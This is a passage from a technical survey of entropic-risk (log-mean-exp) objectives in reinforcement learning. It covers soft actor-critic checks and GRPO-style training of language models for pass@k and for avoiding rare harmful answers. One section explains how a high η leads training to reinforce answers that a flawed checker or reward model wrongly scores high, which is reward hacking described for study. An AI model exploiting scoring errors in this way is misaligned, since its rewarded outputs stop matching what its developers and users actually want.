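plus a bonus for the policy's entropy. The sum covers all the next actions, but s′ is the single next state from the stored transition. Enders and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the target biased, and say that the algorithm performs well anyway.

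The bias removes aversion to the environment's randomness. The soft minimum covers only the agent's own choice of action, so a transition with a 1% chance of disaster has its risk-neutral value at every η. The remaining risk aversion, which concerns the agent's own randomness, disappears as the policy becomes nearly deterministic. The policy likely became nearly deterministic in the experiments, because the entropy bonus dropped to zero after 800,000 of the 2 million training steps.

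Their critic also used the Huber loss, which limits the influence of errors larger than a threshold of 2. In the running example with unscaled rewards, this gives a learned value of 9.98, so rare disasters count for even less than they do in the mean.

The test was a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent collects items and delivers them to a fixed cell. Each delivery earns 15, each move costs 1, and items disappear after ten steps. Enders and colleagues trained agents on one spatial distribution of items and tested them on eleven others. They measured the gain over a simple greedy rule, as a percentage of the gain of an agent trained on the test distribution:

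| Method | Gain on new distributions |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral soft actor-critic | 20% |
| η = −2 | 53% |
| Stronger entropy bonus | 60% |
| Training with some item locations randomised | about 60–80% |

Performance worsened as η fell below −2, and eventually learning collapsed. On the original distribution, risk-averse agents gained up to 114 percentage points more than the risk-neutral one. An optimal risk-neutral policy has the highest mean by definition, so the risk-neutral agent can't have been fully optimised. Enders and colleagues favour the explanation that lower variance made learning easier. The experiment supports training this way, but it isn't evidence about aversion to random outcomes.

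The reported η is also hard to interpret because the algorithm divides each reward by the standard deviation of all the rewards in its buffer. Suppose each step without a delivery gives a reward of −1. If the share of steps with a delivery rises from 1% to 10%, the equivalent of η = −2 in the original units changes from about −1.3 to −0.4, so the agent becomes less averse to a given loss as it improves.

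Udovichenko and colleagues repeated the task at η = −0.1 with losses that do account for random transitions. The Itakura–Saito and softplus losses performed about equally well, but the squared error of exponentials destabilised training. Udovichenko and colleagues too reported only mean returns, with three runs per setting.

### Comparing the learned value with simulated returns

The most direct way to check a trained agent is to freeze its policy, run many episodes from one state and compute the log-mean-exp of the total rewards. Without discounting, the result should match the critic's value for that state. In the running example at η = −0.1, 1,000 episodes give an estimate within about 3 points of the true value, −54.

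If the critic's value stays near the plain average of the returns as η varies, the logarithm probably contains only one next state. A value above the average suggests clipping or a Huber loss. A value below the worst possible return usually means an exponential gradient has made the estimate badly wrong. Running the comparison with a risk-neutral agent first helps, because any mismatch there comes from ordinary training errors, such as the underestimation caused by using the lower of two critics.

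With discounting, the tester should compare a critic trained step by step with one-step targets rather than the whole-return figure. They can restart a simulator many times from the same state and action, record r + γV(s′) each time, and compare the log-mean-exp of these numbers with Q(s,a). This tests only a single backup and would miss an error shared by all the later values, so the check should include states near the end of an episode, where the true values are easy to calculate.

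### Measuring the effective number of samples

The effective sample size described earlier indicates how reliable the simulated value is. For example, if 1,000 episodes contain ten catastrophes, the effective sample size is about 10 at η = −0.1. When it is near 1, repeating the test could give a very different answer.

One can calculate the same number for the gradient weights in each training batch. If it is usually near 1, most updates depend mainly on a single transition, and the learned values will jump around. Recording the share of transitions that reach the clip also helps. If that share is high, the batches may look balanced only because the clip has made the weights equal, and the critic is no longer learning the entropic value.

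### Plotting tail measures against η

A risk-averse agent should give up some average return to improve its worst outcomes. To check this, the designer can train several agents at each of a range of values of η, including zero, and plot their mean return, VaR, CVaR and probability of a serious loss. Flat curves suggest that η has no effect on training, although they can also occur if the policy stays the same across that range. If the mean falls as |η| rises and the other measures don't improve, the agent is probably just learning less well.

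Negative and positive η should also have different effects. Noorani and colleagues trained Cart-Pole agents with policy gradients at η = −0.1, 0 and 0.1 on one pole length and tested them on others. On the original pole, the mean and the CVaR at levels 0.1 and 0.9 hardly differed between the three settings. Agents trained with negative or positive η learned faster and performed better on new lengths than the risk-neutral agents. When both signs help equally, the benefit probably comes from how the exponential changes learning rather than from the agent's risk preference.

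A stricter test is to compute M_η of every agent's returns at every η in the range. At each value, the agents trained with that η should score highest, apart from sampling error. If agents trained at η = −0.01 have a higher soft minimum at η = −0.1 than the agents trained at η = −0.1, the latter haven't optimised their own objective.

### Rescaling rewards and η together

Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing η by ten should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged and make its values ten times larger. If the retrained policy differs by more than the usual variation between runs, some part of the program depends on the unit of reward. Common causes are Huber thresholds, gradient clipping and reward normalisation.

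Multiplying the rewards by ten and dividing η by ten should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. Granados and Pacheco's critic should pass this test because it works with ηQ, which stays the same. Enders and colleagues' algorithm would fail because its normalisation cancels the change in the rewards but not the change in η, so the agent becomes a tenth as risk-averse. Multiplying the rewards by ten without changing η reveals the same fault, because the agent should become more cautious but doesn't.

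### Planting a known catastrophe

None of these checks can show how the agent would treat a disaster that never occurs in its data. A designer with a simulator can add one whose correct value is known. For example, the agent could choose between a sure 5 and the running example's gamble, with the episode ending afterwards. The choice should change at a sharpness of 0.024:

| η | Correct value of the gamble | Correct choice |
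|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 8.0 | Gamble |
| −0.05 | −14.7 | Sure 5 |

An agent that gambles at both settings ignores the catastrophe. One that refuses at both is too pessimistic, perhaps because of a single extreme update early in training. If the choice keeps switching during training, the estimate depends on how recently the last catastrophe occurred, and the agent needs smaller steps or more catastrophes in each batch.

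The test should be run within the full task, because a clipped critic can value the gamble correctly in isolation but incorrectly when its training batches also contain much better states. The test should also include a rarer catastrophe. At η = −0.1 and a catastrophe probability of 0.001, the clipped critic would value the gamble at 8.4 and the agent would take it, even if the critic had passed the test at a probability of 0.01.

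## Soft maxima over sampled answers in language-model training

A critic that learns from stored transitions gets one next state at a time, which makes a log-mean-exp hard to train. Language-model training mostly avoids this problem because the model can write several answers to the same prompt and a program can score them all, so every term of the log-mean-exp is available at once. Each whole answer counts as one action, so training involves no discounting or Bellman backup.

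In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The pass rate p of a prompt is the probability that a single answer to it is right. For users who can check several answers, for example by running tests on code, a more relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. For one prompt this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and benchmarks report the average over prompts.

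Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model has pass rates of 0.6 and 0.1 on two problems, so its pass@1 is 0.35 and its pass@32 is 0.98. If training changes the pass rates to 0.9 and 0, pass@1 rises to 0.45 but pass@32 falls to 0.5.

### How training on the mean reward narrows the answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

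Suppose a model gives one right solution 59% of the time, a different right solution 1% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Assume for simplicity that each of the three has its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to exp(score). One gradient step of size 1 on the mean reward raises the common solution to 70% and lowers the rare one to 0.94%, although both are right. The common solution gains more because the model samples it more often. This drop hardly matters on this problem, but the same network answers every prompt, and the rare approach may be the only one that works on another problem.

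*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) traces the narrowing in GRPO to further causes. GRPO's clipping rule favours increases in probability over decreases. Its penalty for leaving the original model mostly stops probabilities from falling too low and does little to stop them from rising. Every token of a successful answer also gets the same credit. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which GRPO improved single-answer accuracy but reduced pass@k below the original model's.

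### The policy gradient

The alternative is to maximise the log-mean-exp of the rewards, with positive η and the model's own probabilities π(y) as the reference distribution:

J = (1/η) log Σ_y π(y) exp(η r(y))

Differentiating, and writing the gradient of π(y) as π(y) ∇log π(y), gives

∇J = Σ_y π(y) A(y) ∇log π(y)

A(y) = (1/η) [ exp(η r(y)) / E[exp(ηr)] − 1 ]

The −1 doesn't change the gradient, because the probabilities always sum to one, but it reduces the noise in sampled estimates. With N sampled answers, the advantage of answer i is (N w_i − 1)/η, where w_i is its exponentially tilted weight within the group. As η goes to zero this becomes the reward minus the group's mean. (The estimate has a small bias when N is small, as in any log-mean-exp from few samples.)

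For one right answer in a group of eight, plain arithmetic gives:

| η | Objective | Weight of the right answer | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.125 | 12.5% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 51% | 1.55 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 99.8% | 0.87 |

The advantage falls again at η = 8 because it can't exceed (N − 1)/η. If no answer in the group is right, every advantage is zero at any η, so a soft maximum can't reinforce a solution that the model never samples.

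### What η changes when answers are simply right or wrong

With rewards of 0 and 1, the objective depends only on the pass rate:

J = (1/η) log(1 + p(exp(η) − 1))

Its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by

(exp(η) − 1) / (η [1 + p(exp(η) − 1)])

For a single prompt, η therefore changes the size of the update but not its direction. In the example with two right solutions, the rare one loses probability at every η. What η does change is how training divides its effort between prompts. The next table gives each method's weight on a prompt, relative to its weight on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5:

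| Pass rate | Mean reward | GRPO | η = 2 | η = 8 | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

MaxRL maximises the average logarithm of the pass rate, so it weights each prompt by 1/p, where p is the pass rate. In *CurveRL*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that the entropic gradient approaches the mean-reward gradient as η goes to zero and, after multiplication by η, the MaxRL gradient as η goes to infinity. At η = 8 the scaled entropic gradient is already almost the same as the MaxRL gradient. Unlike all the other methods, GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right.

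An objective that is risk-seeking about answers gives priority to the prompts where the model does worst. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for a well-chosen η, the log-mean-exp objective closely approximates the average of pass@1, pass@10, pass@100 and pass@1000. The right η is about 8. At that value, the average and the log-mean-exp are both 0.43 when the pass rate is 1%, and they are 0.69 and 0.71 when it is 10%. For very hard prompts, the log-mean-exp behaves like pass@k with k = (exp(η) − 1)/η, which is 3.2 at η = 2 and 372 at η = 8. A designer who knows roughly how many answers users will check can use this relation to choose η.

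### Risk-sensitive GRPO on mathematics

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the entropic advantage in GRPO and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Its motivating example has 100 actions. The starting policy is concentrated near an action worth 0.6, and the best action, worth 1.0, lies elsewhere. Policies trained with η below 4 stayed at 0.6, while those trained with η of 4 or more reached 1.0.

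They also prove that, for any starting policy, a large enough η makes the next gradient step raise the probability of the best action, but that beyond some point a larger η makes the step less effective. The earlier example with three solutions shows both effects if the reward for the common solution is only 0.6. A small step on the mean reward then lowers the probability of the rare, fully correct solution. A small step on the soft maximum raises that probability once η exceeds about 2.9, and raises it most near η = 14.

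This argument applies only when answers can earn partial credit. If rewards are either 0 or 1, training cannot get stuck on an answer worth 0.6, so the results on mathematics must come mainly from the greater weight on hard prompts, which Jiang and colleagues also describe.

They trained five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores in percent, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@32 after it, for three of the models:

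| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-sensitive GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Risk-sensitive GRPO scored 3 to 5 points higher than GRPO on pass@32, and the same or higher on pass@1. Five of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each, so for the smallest model the gain is about eight to ten more problems solved. Two methods that optimise pass@k directly scored higher than risk-sensitive GRPO on pass@32 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B (51.0 and 49.8) but lower on pass@1 (26.2 and 26.3).

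The advantage over the original model is less consistent. GRPO lowered the average pass@32 of Llama 3.1 8B from 27.9 to 21.0. The risk-sensitive version recovered only part of this drop, and on MATH500, the largest benchmark, it scored 83.8, compared with 89.6 before training. The original Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B models both still scored higher at high k than their risk-sensitive versions.

Jiang and colleagues compared η = 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models. At higher η, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward grew more slowly. They recommend η = 2 as a compromise.

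Jiang and colleagues also looked at individual problems for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the new method, 8% of all problems went from never solved under GRPO to solved in up to 40% of attempts, and 3% went the other way. Another 3% went from always solved to usually solved, and 1% went the other way. One would expect these changes when training moves effort towards hard prompts. The new method also produced more distinct final answers per problem, which they take as a sign of more diverse reasoning. But a competition problem normally has one right final answer, so most of the additional answers must have been wrong.

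### DecompRL on programming

Decugis and colleagues train a model to split a programming problem into functions and write several versions of each. Six functions with eight versions each give 48 pieces of code, which can be combined into 8⁶ = 262,144 candidate solutions. During training, the researchers evaluate up to 512 combinations per problem.

Because each piece appears in many combinations, the method credits it with the log-mean-exp of all the rewards minus the log-mean-exp of the rewards from combinations without that piece. A hard maximum would rarely give any credit. If two of eight independent answers are right, removing either one leaves the maximum at 1, so both get zero. With the soft maximum at η = 2, each gets 0.15.

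They also trained ordinary whole-program models with log-mean-exp, which is the more direct test of the objective. One used 16 answers per prompt and η = 3.3, the other 48 answers and η = 10. (The paper gives temperatures of 0.3 and 0.1.) The table gives the share of 279 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen 2.5 7B solved within a budget of generated tokens:

| Tokens per problem | Before training | GRPO | η = 3.3 | η = 10 | Trained on pass@8 | DecompRL |
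|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% | 19% | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 32% | 31% | 30% | 31% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 40% | 40% | 39% | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 44% | 46% | 44% | 46% | 48% |

Log-mean-exp barely improved whole-program models. Its largest gain over GRPO was 2 points, or about six problems, and the higher η lost 6 points at the smallest budget. GRPO beat the untrained model at every budget, so log-mean-exp had no loss from narrowing to recover. The formula for hard prompts matches η = 3.3 to pass@8, and the results in those two columns are close.

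DecompRL did better than every other method from 50,000 tokens up, but worse at 5,000 and 10,000. Most of its advantage probably comes from recombining code. One test on a 32-billion-parameter model compared log-mean-exp at η = 33 with a softmax-weighted mean, which is the Boltzmann average, at η = 2. Rewards collapsed during training with the Boltzmann average. Because the comparison changed both the formula and the sharpness, it doesn't show which mattered. The effect of η on the number of functions is also unclear, since the paper states in one place that a lower temperature makes the model's decompositions shrink faster and in another that it delays the shrinking.

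### Which utility suits which aim

Sun and colleagues argue that no weighting of prompts is best for every purpose. Choosing between the mean reward, GRPO and MaxRL means choosing an attitude to risk, and the entropic family connects the mean reward to MaxRL. The mean reward suits cases where users see one answer, while more weight on hard prompts makes sense if they can check hundreds. Justifying MaxRL by maximum likelihood does not make it an exception, because the usual optimality results for maximum likelihood assume a fixed source of data, while a language model generates its own training answers.

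Their own method, CurveRL, weights a prompt by how its pass rate compares with those of other recent prompts. They trained two Qwen3 models on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per prompt. Average scores on five benchmarks, again as pass@1 and then pass@64, were:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5 / 33.8 | 16.5 / 41.4 |
| GRPO | 16.1 / 32.6 | 25.1 / 43.7 |
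| MaxRL | 16.9 / 37.7 | 26.4 / 48.7 |
| CurveRL | 17.1 / 39.9 | 26.7 / 53.4 |

MaxRL improved on GRPO in both columns, which is indirect evidence for a high η. Sun and colleagues didn't train with the entropic objective itself, and their version of MaxRL approximates the logarithm with a finite series. CurveRL's further gain shows that a weight based only on a prompt's own pass rate, as in log-mean-exp, can be improved on.

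### Errors in the reward

A positive η over a model's own answers is reasonable when someone will check several of them. But it also gives extra weight to answers that are scored too high by mistake, much as a soft maximum over random outcomes gives extra weight to lucky ones. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of the answers to a problem that the model can't solve. The problem then has an apparent pass rate of 0.01, so it gets 3.9 times the weight of a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 at η = 2, and 48 times at η = 8. Training then teaches the model to produce the answers that the checker wrongly accepts.

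Many tasks have no checker, so a second network, the reward model, scores the answers. If n = 16 answers are equally good and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ = 0.5, the largest error begins to dominate at about η = √(2 log n)/σ ≈ 4.7. At η = 8, the update mostly reinforces whichever answer the reward model overrated most. The three studies used unit tests or checks of final answers, so their results at η = 8 or 10 shouldn't be carried over to learned rewards.

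### Negative η and rare harmful answers

With negative η, the same gradient concentrates on the worst answers. If one answer in 16 is harmful and has a reward of −1 while the others have 0, setting η = −2 raises its weight from 6% to 33% and changes its advantage from −0.94 to −2.14. But if the model gives such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16% of groups of 16 contain one.

The objective also depends on whether the average over prompts is taken inside or outside the logarithm. Jiang and colleagues take the log-mean-exp within each prompt and then an ordinary mean over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always leads to an answer worth −100 and the rest lead to answers worth 0. Their objective is then −0.1 at every η. Applying log-mean-exp to all prompts and answers together gives −31 at η = −0.1, so a designer who worries about rare prompts needs this second version.

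Work on rare harmful answers has mostly used CVaR. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) first trains a model on nearly all the data, so that it learns to do the task, and then on its most toxic or negative outputs. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that such methods fix risk aversion during training. They instead train a single model whose risk aversion users can change afterwards, and report that it adapts across several benchmarks.

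The entropic methods instead measure risk over spans of text or over policies. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies log-mean-exp to the losses on short spans of text, which gives more weight to the spans with the highest losses. It recalculates η at each training step from a fixed KL budget, as EVaR does, so the designer doesn't have to choose η in units of the loss. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is meant to preserve a model's safety training when someone later fine-tunes the model for another task. Horwitz and colleagues describe it as GRPO with an entropic risk objective over all policies within a KL limit.

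Horwitz and colleagues' own experiment compares a model's answers with those of an opponent, and the risk measure covers the opponent's possible answers. They fine-tuned models on a dataset with labels for both helpfulness and harm. An answer won if a language model preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. The table gives the average win rate, in percent, on the worst 12.5% of prompts:

| Training objective | Random prompts | Prompts with the most severe harm |
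|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 57.2 ± 5.7 |
| Entropic, τ = 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 54.8 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic, τ = 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 60.9 ± 4.8 |
| CVaR at level 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 56.5 ± 5.6 |

The entropic model with τ = 10 did best, but the uncertainties are large, and τ = 5 did worse than the mean on the most severe prompts. The figures come from 100 samples, so the worst 12.5% is only about a dozen prompts. The experiment also measures win rate against opponents, which can improve even if the model gives seriously harmful answers just as often.

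The evidence for negative η is therefore weaker than the evidence for positive η. Jiang and colleagues tested a soft maximum on several models, directly on the measure it should improve, and the null result from programming helps show where it makes little difference. A comparable test of a soft minimum would involve training a model on its own answers and counting the harmful ones in enough attempts to detect a change. If the rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000, that would take at least tens of thousands of attempts.
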